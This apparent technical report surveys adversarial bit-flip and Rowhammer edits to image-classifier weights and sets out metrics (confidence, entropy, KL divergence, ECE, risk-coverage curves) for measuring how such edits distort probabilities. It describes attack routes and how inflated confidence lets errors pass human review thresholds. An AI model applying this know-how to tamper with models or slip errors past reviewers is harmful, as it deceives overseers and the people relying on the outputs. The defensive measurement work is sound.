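# Measuring how adversarial weight edits shift confidence, entropy and calibration in deep classifiers

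## Classifier probabilities and the ways weights get changed

A deep classifier is a neural network of many layers that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives each class a probability. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training and then stored in a file and in memory. Anyone who can write to that file or memory can change the classes the network picks, the probabilities it gives them, or both. Security researchers have studied such tampering since the late 2010s, mostly by measuring accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly. Measuring changes in the probabilities requires other metrics, usually mean confidence, entropy (how widely the probability spreads over the classes) and calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time).

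### From logits to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, and the class with the highest logit becomes the predicted label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the sum of them all. For logits z₁ to z_K over K classes, the probability of class k is

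p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and fox produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "cat" and the confidence, meaning the largest probability, is 0.67. If the logits were 4, 2 and 0, the label would still be "cat", but the confidence would be 0.87. The label depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on how far that logit is above the others, so a change in the weights can change the confidence without changing the label. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that the 0.67 is correct, because it returns numbers that add up to one for any finite logits, including those of a damaged network.

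### Weights as stored bits

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a stored number called a bias to each output, and usually passes the result through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In this report, "weights" includes biases unless the difference matters. VGG16, an image classifier often used in this research, has about 138 million weights.

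Software commonly stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. How much flipping a bit changes the weight depends heavily on the bit's position. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the number 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping a bit far down the mantissa changes it by less than 0.00001, while flipping the top exponent bit produces 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a number with 38 digits.

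Many deployed networks use small integers instead, to save memory. The conversion, called quantization, divides the weights of a layer by a common step size and rounds them to whole numbers, typically 8-bit ones between −128 and 127. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a weight stored as 85, which becomes −43 when a single bit flips. This jump of 128 steps is the largest that one flip can cause in this format, and the weight stays inside the format's narrow range. Quantized networks usually keep biases and a few other small groups of numbers at higher precision, though.

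### Accidents, tampering and attacks on the input

Stored bits sometimes change by accident, for instance when radiation strikes a memory cell or when memory runs at too low a voltage. These random faults can land anywhere, whereas an adversarial weight edit is chosen for the harm it does. The distinction matters because most individual changes do very little. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, lost no more than 5% accuracy with random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. The average harm from random hardware faults and the worst harm an attacker can cause are therefore poor guides to each other.

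To compare edits, researchers fix an edit budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, count the stored bits that differ between the clean model and the edited one. Zhang and colleagues limit both the number of weights the attacker may change and the number of bits changed in each, and by default they allow only one weight. A budget can also cap the numerical size of the change. These budgets do not convert into one another, because flipping one bit can change a weight's value by a tiny or an enormous amount, as the example of 0.15625 shows.

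Weight edits also differ from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause an unmodified network to make errors. An attacker using adversarial examples has to alter each input separately, but a single weight edit affects every later input until someone reloads a clean copy of the network. Rakin and colleagues note that input attacks can drive accuracy to 0% because they tailor the error to each image, whereas their own weight edits reduced the accuracy of ten-class networks to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

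### Routes to the weights and reasons to change them

The simplest way to change a model's weights is to edit the model file, which requires only write permission. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, list file-system intrusions, compromised firmware and peripherals with direct memory access among the possible routes. Attackers can also disturb the hardware, and *BARE-AI* (2026) mentions voltage and clock glitches as well as electromagnetic and laser interference. Most attention has gone to Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy access to some rows of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows.

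In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and single flips lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. They assumed that the card's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that error correction no longer fully protects some workstation cards. They demonstrated crashes and privilege escalation on these cards but did not alter a classifier. These are all laboratory results, and in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, a trade-press article on related research, Sims notes that nobody had reported Rowhammer in the wild.

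What a defender should measure depends on the attacker's goal. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy as much as possible with a few bit flips, from targeted attacks, which make the network mispredict specific inputs while preserving accuracy on the rest. In a side experiment on targeted attacks, Hong and colleagues found single flips that made the network assign a chosen image to a chosen wrong class while overall accuracy fell by less than 5% of its original value. An edit can also install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

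The remaining aim is to alter the confidence itself. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) illustrates this with changes to the input rather than the weights. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, still labels a slightly altered photograph of a Samoyed dog correctly, but with 2.3% confidence. A different alteration of the same size produces a wrong label with 76% confidence. Someone who controlled the weights could want either effect across all inputs. Inflated confidence would let errors pass a check that covers only low-confidence predictions, while deflated confidence would give reviewers more cases than they could handle.

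### Accuracy as the first yardstick

The early experiments tested how few flipped bits could ruin a classifier. Hong and colleagues used 19 image classifiers of six basic designs, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They flipped one bit, measured accuracy, and restored the bit before flipping the next. They did this for every bit of every parameter in the eight digit classifiers. Doing the same for VGG16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger networks they flipped only exponent bits and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images. For the ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 parameters.

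They measured damage by the relative accuracy drop, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the original accuracy. A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits, alone, caused a relative drop of more than 10%. In nearly every model, between 40% and 50% of the parameters were vulnerable. One digit classifier reached 99% because it used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through. All 19 models contained parameters where a single flip caused a relative drop of more than 90%, though the wording in the abstract is "most" rather than all. With ten classes, a drop that large leaves a network about as accurate as guessing.

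Hong and colleagues also simulated Rowhammer attacks in which the attacker could not choose which bits to flip, using recorded data on 12 memory chips. They ran 25 simulations per chip, and an average of 15.6 of these damaged the model. The program crashed in only six of the 300 runs, so the damaged classifier usually kept returning labels and probabilities.

Hong and colleagues found that storing LeNet-5, a digit classifier, as 8-bit integers reduced the share of parameters vulnerable to a single bit flip from 49% to zero. In the same year, Rakin and colleagues also tested quantized networks but allowed several flips, chosen for maximum damage. The accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet fell from 69.8% to 0.1% after 13 flips among some 93 million bits (the median of five trials). ResNet-50 needed 11 flips and AlexNet, an older design, needed 17. Flipping 100 bits of ResNet-18 at random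 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results are compatible because a network can withstand any single flip and still fail after a dozen well-chosen ones. A small digit classifier is also weak evidence about networks for a thousand classes.

Flipping the sign of a few weights can severely damage a classifier, even though the size of each weight stays the same. Galil and colleagues tested sign flips on 48 ImageNet classifiers. Two flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy, and with ten flips, 43 of the 48 models lost more than 60% of theirs. Random sign flips, even up to 100,000 of them, often made little difference. Hong and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that flipping a sign bit cannot do severe damage, because most weights lie between −1 and 1 and changing the sign moves such a weight by at most two, but their ImageNet runs never tested sign bits. A check that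 looks only for abnormally large values will miss sign flips.

The case for integer storage has also weakened. Abumandour and colleagues tested random bit flips in six quantized classifiers, five for images and one for spoken commands, which have 8-bit weights and 32-bit integer biases. Averaged over many flips, the squared change in the logits was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the typical bias tensor (block of stored numbers) as for the typical weight tensor. The 8-bit tensors hold at least 90% of the stored bits in every network, so a random fault nearly always lands where it has little effect. Integer storage therefore protects well against random faults but poorly against an adversary, who can target the biases.

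### Equal accuracy, different confidence

Rakin and colleagues describe their ruined ResNet-18, which has an accuracy of 0.1% on a thousand classes, as a "random output generator". A network that returns the same class for every image with near certainty could also have that accuracy, so an evaluator cannot tell from accuracy alone which of the two the edit has produced.

The difference matters in practice when someone acts on the confidence. Suppose a clinic or factory accepts every label with a confidence of 0.9 or more and sends the rest to a person. The test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. One edited model spreads its probability almost evenly, with 0.11 on the top class, and picks labels unrelated to the image. Another predicts "ship" with 0.99 confidence every time. Both are about 10% accurate. With the first model, a person has to check all 1,000 images, which is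 expensive and soon noticed, but no wrong label is accepted automatically. With the second, all 1,000 labels are accepted automatically and 900 of them are wrong.

This can happen even when the edited networks still classify most images correctly. Two edited models can each get 900 of the 1,000 images right, but one may make its 100 errors at a confidence near 0.5 while the other makes them at 0.97. The threshold then flags all of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

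Attacks on inputs can make a classifier dangerously confident as it becomes less accurate. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tests three such attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, across 16 datasets. On most of the datasets, accuracy and entropy both fell, and lower entropy means that the model concentrated its probability more tightly. These experiments did not change the weights, and weight edits may not have the same effect.

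Formal guarantees also rarely cover confidence. According to *CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical image classification, methods that certify a classifier against altered inputs guarantee almost exclusively that the label will stay the same. In healthcare, the confidence often determines what happens next to the patient.

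## The measures: formulas, units and what each needs

Accuracy could not distinguish the edited models in the examples above, so an evaluator has to measure the probabilities. Several measures need only the outputs of the clean and edited models. The rest also need the correct class of every test input, which a defender watching a deployed classifier rarely has.

In this example, an input has three possible classes, and the first is correct. The clean model gives the classes probabilities p = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), and the edited model gives them q = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Both models predict the first class, so accuracy doesn't change. For a whole test set, the evaluator usually computes a measure for each input, averages the results, and subtracts the clean model's average from the edited model's.

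### Confidence, entropy and margin

In symbols, the confidence for K classes is

c = max(p₁, …, p_K).

Mean predictive confidence is the average of the largest class probability over the test set. It has no unit and lies between 1/K and 1, because the largest of K probabilities that add up to one must be at least 1/K. In the example it falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Some researchers would report this as a 30% drop, meaning percentage points, and others as a 33% drop, relative to the clean value, so a percentage is ambiguous unless its base is given.

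Entropy takes in all the probabilities:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. It is zero when one class gets everything and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes get the same. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and a logarithm to base 2 gives bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum is 1.10 nats for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand, so entropies from data sets with different numbers of classes are comparable only after division by ln K. The edit in the example raises the entropy from 0.386 to 0.898 nats, or from 35% to 82% of the maximum.

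Confidence and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but an edit can lower both. If an edit changed an output from (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) to (0.55, 0.45, 0), confidence would fall by 0.05, suggesting a less certain model, while entropy would fall from 0.950 to 0.688 nats, suggesting a more certain one. This cannot happen with two classes, because confidence then determines entropy. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, an output with a confidence of 0.6 can have any entropy from 0.67 nats, if one other class gets the remaining 0.4, to 3.44 nats, if the other 999 classes share it equally. Evaluations on ImageNet should therefore report both measures.

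The margin is the difference between the two largest values, either probabilities or logits. The probability margin lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it falls from 0.83 to 0.30. The logit margin has no upper limit. It equals the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels, so here it falls from ln(0.90/0.07) = 2.55 to ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. The logit margin can still distinguish between outputs whose top probabilities are too close to 1 to tell apart. Logit margins of 10 and 20 can both give a confidence that rounds to 1.00, but the prediction with a margin of 20 is much harder to overturn.

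Margin and entropy can also rank outputs differently by certainty. Of the two outputs with a confidence of 0.6, the first has the smaller margin (0.2 against 0.4), but the second has the larger entropy. The margin better indicates how close the label is to changing, whereas entropy also reflects probability that shifts to classes far from being predicted.

### Comparing the two models input by input

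A difference between two averages can hide large changes on individual inputs. If an edit raises confidence by 0.2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, mean predictive confidence stays the same. To detect such changes, an evaluator can compare the clean and edited outputs for each input before averaging.

The simplest such comparison is the share of changed labels, which is the number of inputs on which the two models choose different classes, divided by the total number of inputs, N. It lies between 0 and 1 and can be computed without knowing the correct classes. Accuracy can never change by more than this share, because an input only gains or loses a correct prediction if its predicted label changes. But accuracy can change by much less. If an edit corrects 50 of 1,000 predictions and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the labels have changed.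 In the worked example, the predicted label does not change, so the input adds nothing to the share.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the clean to the edited output compares all the probabilities:

D(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K).

The three terms in the example are 0.365, −0.102 and −0.036, which add up to 0.227 nats. The divergence is zero only if the outputs are identical, and it has no upper limit. It is not symmetric (swapping p and q gives 0.314 nats), so anyone reporting it has to state the order.

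If the edited model gives a class a probability of exactly zero and the clean model does not, the divergence is infinite, and so is its average over the test set. Weight edits can cause this because a single enormous weight can drive the logits far apart, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to zero once its logit is a little over 100 below the largest. Computing the log probabilities directly from the logits avoids this rounding, as long as the logits are finite.

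### Log-loss and Brier score

None of the measures so far shows whether an edit did harm, because a fall in confidence is desirable when the model misclassifies an input but not when it classifies it correctly. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs the correct class, y.

The negative log-likelihood, also called log-loss or cross-entropy loss, is

L = −ln p_y,

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is zero for a certain and correct prediction and has no upper limit, and a model that spreads its probability evenly scores ln K. In the example it rises from 0.105 to 0.511 nats. If the second class had been the correct one, the same edit would have lowered the log-loss from 2.659 to 1.204, while the changes in confidence, entropy, margin and divergence would have been identical.

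If the clean model is perfectly calibrated, the Kullback-Leibler divergence equals the average log-loss that the edit adds. For example, suppose that among many inputs with the output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the three classes are correct 90%, 7% and 3% of the time. The edit then raises the average log-loss on those inputs by 0.227 nats, which is the divergence. If the clean model is badly calibrated, the divergence still measures how far the output has moved, but no longer measures the increase in log-loss.

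The Brier score is the squared distance between the output and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class:

B = (p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_K − y_K)².

The clean output scores 0.10² + 0.07² + 0.03² = 0.016 and the edited output scores 0.260. The worst possible score is 2, for a prediction that is certain and wrong. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses a top-label version, which is the squared difference between the confidence and 1 if the prediction is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. This version ranges from 0 to 1, and here it rises from 0.01 to 0.16. Many papers use the same name for both versions, but their values are not comparable.

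Log-loss and the Brier score differ most on confident errors. An input whose correct class gets a probability of one in a million has a log-loss of 13.8 nats, whereas the Brier score for any single input is at most 2. After a destructive edit, the average log-loss may therefore reflect only the few worst inputs.

Both are proper scores, meaning that predicting the true distribution gives the best expected value (Gruber and Buettner, 2022, *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*). Exaggerating confidence therefore doesn't improve a model's expected score. But neither score measures calibration alone. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) restates a known result that splits the expected value of any proper score into the calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfectly correcting the model's probabilities. That remaining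 uncertainty grows when the outputs carry less information about the class.

The split shows up in a group of inputs for which the clean model always has a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time. Its average top-label Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. One edit lowers every confidence to 0.60 without changing any predicted labels. The score doubles to 0.18, and the whole increase is calibration error, (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.09. A second edit lowers every confidence to 0.60 but also reduces accuracy to 60%. The score rises to 0.24 although the edited model is perfectly calibrated, because its predictions are less informative.

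Gruber and Buettner use this split to measure recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training. When the adjustment is reversible, so that different outputs stay different, the second part cannot change, so the change in the score equals the change in calibration error. The same holds for a weight edit that only remaps the outputs reversibly. Most weight edits also change the outputs in ways that can't be reversed, so a rise in log-loss or Brier score could come from either part or both.

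### Two measures from hardware-fault research

Engineers who study accidental hardware errors had earlier faced the same problem of deciding when an output counts as corrupted. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated single bit flips in the circuits that run a classifier. They used four criteria rather than comparing outputs bit by bit, which would have been too strict because a tiny change in a probability rarely matters. Two criteria concern the label. One counts an output as corrupted if its top class differs from that of the fault-free run, and the other if its top class is not among the fault-free run's top five. The remaining two concern confidence, and count an output as corrupted when the score of the top class "varies by more than +/-10% of its fault-free execution", or by more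 than 20%.

That wording most naturally means a relative change, so for a clean confidence of 0.90, a 10% change is 0.09. A retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, shortens the definition to a score that varies by more than 10% or 20%, which could mean either a relative or an absolute change. In the worked example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 exceeds both limits on either reading. A fall from 0.30 to 0.25 would exceed the 10% limit as a relative change (17%) but not as an absolute one (5 percentage points). Hong and colleagues apply their 10% limit to loss of accuracy rather than to a change in confidence, and Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the same limit in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*.

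For the ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues found little difference between the four counts. With a thousand classes, a fault that changed the top class usually also pushed it out of the old top five and moved the confidence by more than 20%. For a small ten-class network, however, the top-five count was low and the confidence counts were high. One of the ImageNet networks had no softmax layer and so produced no confidences. Li and colleagues then reported only changes of the top class, which was reasonable for random faults, since most have either no effect or a large one. This measure would be a poor choice for adversarial weight edits, because the attacker may aim to change the confidence and keep the label.

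A threshold also discards information. A fall of 9% counts as nothing and a fall of 90% counts the same as a fall of 11%. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, replaced the count with a continuous measure, the average absolute change in log-loss over N injected faults:

ΔL = (|L_clean − L₁| + … + |L_clean − L_N|) / N.

The edit in the example contributes |0.105 − 0.511| = 0.405 nats. Because of the absolute value, improvements and deteriorations add up instead of cancelling, so ΔL measures disturbance rather than harm. Mahmoud and colleagues also left out every image that the clean network misclassified. They injected faults into feature maps (a network's intermediate results) rather than stored weights, but the formula works the same way for weight edits.

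A continuous measure has the largest advantage when label changes are rare. Li and colleagues' retrospective lists a probability of 0.0025 that an error in the 8-bit version of ResNet50 reaches the output. At that rate, a thousand injections would change two or three labels, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 60% of its value. The other 997 or so injections would all count as zeros, even if some lowered the confidence by 0.3 and others by 0.0003. A continuous measure would record these differences. If the changes in loss had a standard deviation of twice their mean, a thousand injections would estimate that mean with a standard error of about 6% of its value.

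Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by ranking the feature maps of several networks by vulnerability. For AlexNet, their reference was the ranking by misclassifications after 12,288 injections per feature map. The rankings by misclassifications and by loss both approached this reference as the number of injections grew, and the loss-based ranking did so with fewer injections. For ResNet50, 256 injections per map gave nearly the same loss-based result as 2,048, which they say could cut running time tenfold. The agreement at high injection counts matters as much as the speed, because it indicates that the loss-based measure tracks misclassifications. However, these tests used random errors, and an adversary could choose an edit that changes the loss a lot without changing the predicted labels, or one that changes the labels with little effect on the loss.

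### The confidence gap and the expected calibration error

The confidence gap is mean predictive confidence minus accuracy. It is positive when a model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. For example, a clean model with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90% has a gap of zero. An edit that lowers its mean confidence to 0.60 without changing any predicted labels produces a gap of −0.30. Emde and colleagues use the same phrase for a different quantity, the distance between confidence and correctness on a single prediction.

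A gap near zero doesn't prove good calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model makes 500 predictions at 0.95 confidence, of which 85% are right, and 500 at 0.65 confidence, of which 75% are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the gap is zero, although the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first 500 and underconfident by 0.10 on the rest.

The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation by grouping predictions with similar confidence. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, called bins, and sorts the predictions into them. For each bin m, which contains n_m of the N predictions, the evaluator computes the average confidence, conf_m, and the share of correct predictions, acc_m. Then

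ECE = (n₁/N) |conf₁ − acc₁| + … + (n_M/N) |conf_M − acc_M|.

In the example with 1,000 predictions, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. It ranges from 0 to 1, and many papers print it as a percentage. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that a nonzero value can mix the two. ECE and the confidence gap therefore belong together in a report.

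ECE can change greatly while accuracy and the share of changed labels stay the same. Emde and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs so that ResNet50 kept every predicted label but gave less probability to the correct class, and ECE rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. An alteration of the same size in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.06%, so an attack can also improve calibration. These attacks altered the input rather than the weights.

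The two calibration measures obey a simple inequality: ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the confidence gap. Mean confidence over the test set is the average of the bins' confidences, weighted by the number of predictions in each, and accuracy is the same weighted average of the bins' accuracies. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = (n₁/N)(conf₁ − acc₁) + … + (n_M/N)(conf_M − acc_M).

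The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of its terms. Applying this to the right-hand side turns it into the formula for ECE, so

|gap| ≤ ECE.

The two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions, for example when the model is overconfident in every bin.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove an equivalent theorem in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as the average of one minus the confidence on correct ones. ECE is at least the absolute difference between overconfidence times the error rate and underconfidence times the accuracy. This difference is another way of writing the confidence gap. The inequality also follows directly from the formula for ECE in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), which uses the average of correctness minus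 confidence in each bin.

The inequality lets a reader check published numbers. If a paper reports that an edited model has a mean confidence of 62%, an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of 5%, at least one figure must be wrong or come from different data, because ECE cannot be below the 28-point gap between accuracy and mean confidence. The check works for any number of bins and any test set. It fails if the evaluator used the midpoint of each bin instead of its average confidence, or subtracted a correction from ECE.

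A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. Wenger and colleagues point out that when two classes are equally common, a model that always has a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, an edit that reduces a ten-class network to uniform guessing gives it an ECE of zero on a balanced test set, because its confidence and accuracy are both 10%. ECE also does not measure calibration for the classes below the top one. Gruber and Buettner give the example of an aggressive cancer, which may call for action even if it is not the most likely diagnosis. They prove that ECE can be zero while the full set of probabilities is far from calibrated.

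### Why ECE is hard to estimate

Binning can make ECE too high or too low. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel, as they do in the confidence gap, which is ECE with a single bin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the binned value, computed for the whole population of inputs, never exceeds the true calibration error. It also gives a two-bin example where the true error is 0.5 and the binned value is close to zero.

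Small samples, by contrast, bias ECE upward. Suppose a bin has 20 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.80, from a model that is right 80% of the time. The number of correct answers will usually differ from 16. If it is 14 or 18, the bin's measured error is 0.10. Because the formula takes absolute values, too many and too few correct answers both add to ECE. The measured error averages about 0.07, even though the true error is zero. With 2,000 predictions in the bin, this average falls to about 0.007.

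Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in estimates of calibration error using simulated models whose true error they could calculate. One simulated model was perfectly calibrated and had the same spread of confidences as a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated its calibration error from samples of 200 predictions, using 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice. Across a million samples, the estimates were systematically well above the true value of zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

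This bias can distort a before-and-after comparison because it may differ between the two models. Gruber and Buettner show that the upward bias shrinks more steeply with sample size when the true ECE is low. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* argues that possible underestimation matters little when only differences in ECE are of interest, but that requires the bias to be the same on both sides. Suppose the clean model is the calibrated one above, with 20 predictions in the bin, and an edit lowers its confidence from 0.80 to 0.50 without changing any predicted labels. The true ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. The average estimate is about 0.07 before the edit and about 0.30 after it, because an error of 0.30 is too large for sampling noise to reverse its sign. The measured increase is therefore 0.23, about a quarter too small.

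ECE also depends on the number of bins. More bins reduce the cancellation inside each bin but leave fewer predictions in it, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimizes those bounds. An ECE reported without its number of bins and sample size is therefore hard to interpret.

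Equal-width bins have another weakness in experiments on weight edits. A good clean classifier puts most of its predictions into the top bin, while an edit that lowers confidence spreads them over many bins, each with fewer predictions. Part of the change in ECE then comes from the binning rather than the model. Equal-count bins, which each contain the same number of predictions, avoid this, and Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased in general. They recommend two estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias and did better for perfectly calibrated models. The other uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, and did better for miscalibrated models. This second estimator assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy, which is reasonable for a trained network but not for a deliberately damaged one.

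Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. Their method fits a function that corrects the model's probabilities on one part of the test set, then measures how much the correction lowers a suitable loss on the rest. A perfect correction would lower the loss by exactly the calibration error. An imperfect one lowers it by less, so on average the estimate doesn't exceed the true error. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In Berta and colleagues' own benchmark, built from real classifiers, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems. An evaluator who finds a large increase with this method can be fairly sure that upward bias didn't produce it, but can conclude little from a small increase.

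### The risk-coverage curve

Where a system accepts confident predictions and sends the rest to a person, the evaluator needs to know how many errors get through. For a threshold τ, coverage is the share of inputs with a confidence of at least τ. Selective risk is the share of errors among these accepted predictions:

selective risk(τ) = (wrong predictions with c ≥ τ) / (all predictions with c ≥ τ).

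The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls from the highest confidence to the lowest. At full coverage the risk equals the overall error rate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) lists the probability margin and negative entropy as alternatives to confidence for ranking predictions.

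The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the average of the selective risks at coverages 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. Suppose a model makes five predictions which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.197. If an edit moves the first error to the top of the ranking, the risks become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average rises to 0.497. Accuracy is 60% in both cases. A random order would give 0.40 on average, so after the edit, ranking by confidence separates errors from correct predictions less well than ranking at random.

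The size of that jump has drawn criticism. Zhou and colleagues show that in a large population AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with confidence no higher than that of the error. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this excessive. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, rather than accepted predictions, and average the result over all coverages. For the five predictions above, this average rises only from 0.16 to 0.24. Switching to their measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. Their version measures how often an undetected error occurs per input processed, while selective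 risk measures how often an accepted prediction is wrong. An evaluator who knows the deployed threshold can report both risks at that point.

AURC depends only on which predictions are wrong and how all predictions rank by confidence. An edit that lowers every confidence but preserves the ranking and the errors leaves AURC unchanged, even if no prediction passes the old threshold. Calibration measures, by contrast, can change a lot even when the ranking stays the same.

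An edited model may give many inputs a confidence of exactly 1, so AURC must be computed in a way that handles ties correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation treats tied predictions as if they had an order, which adds considerable noise. A correct implementation accepts all predictions with the same confidence in a single step. If the edit gives every input the same confidence, the risk-coverage curve has only one point, at full coverage.

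### Which measure answers which question

No single measure covers confidence, calibration and the ranking of errors. In the table below, K is the number of classes, and the last column shows whether the evaluator needs the correct class of each test input.

| Question | Measure | Range | Correct classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure is the model of its chosen class? | Mean predictive confidence | 1/K to 1 | No |
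| How widely does the probability spread? | Entropy | 0 to ln K nats | No |
| How close is the second-placed class? | Margin | 0 to 1 (probabilities); 0 upwards (logits) | No |
| How often did the edit change the predicted class? | Share of changed labels | 0 to 1 | No |
| How far did the whole output move? | Kullback-Leibler divergence, clean to edited | 0 upwards, in nats | No |
| How often did confidence move past a set tolerance? | 10% and 20% counts of Li and colleagues | 0 to 1, as a share of tests | No |
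| How strongly did the edit disturb the loss, for better or worse? | Mean absolute change in log-loss | 0 upwards, in nats | Yes |
| How much probability does the correct class receive? | Log-loss | 0 upwards, in nats | Yes |
| How far is the output from the correct answer, with a capped penalty? | Brier score | 0 to 2 (top-label version: 0 to 1) | Yes |
| Is the model over- or underconfident on average? | Confidence gap | 1/K − 1 to 1 | Yes |
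| Does confidence match accuracy at each level of confidence? | ECE | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| How many accepted predictions are wrong at a given threshold? | Selective risk, reported with coverage | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| How well does confidence keep errors out across all thresholds? | AURC | 0 to 1 | Yes |

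## How a change in the weights reaches the predicted probabilities

Confidence, entropy and calibration all depend on the predicted probabilities, which a weight edit can change only through the logits. The effect depends on how far the edit moves the logits relative to each other and on how certain the model was beforehand.

### From logit changes to probability changes

Suppose that, for some input, an edit adds Δ₁ to the logit of the first class, Δ₂ to that of the second, and so on. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, so the new probability of class k is

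p_k exp(Δ_k) / (p₁ exp(Δ₁) + … + p_K exp(Δ_K)).

This holds for changes of any size. If the changes are small, exp(Δ_k) is close to 1 + Δ_k. The denominator is then close to 1 + A, where A = p₁Δ₁ + … + p_KΔ_K is the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities. Dividing, and dropping products of small numbers, leaves

change in p_k ≈ p_k (Δ_k − A).

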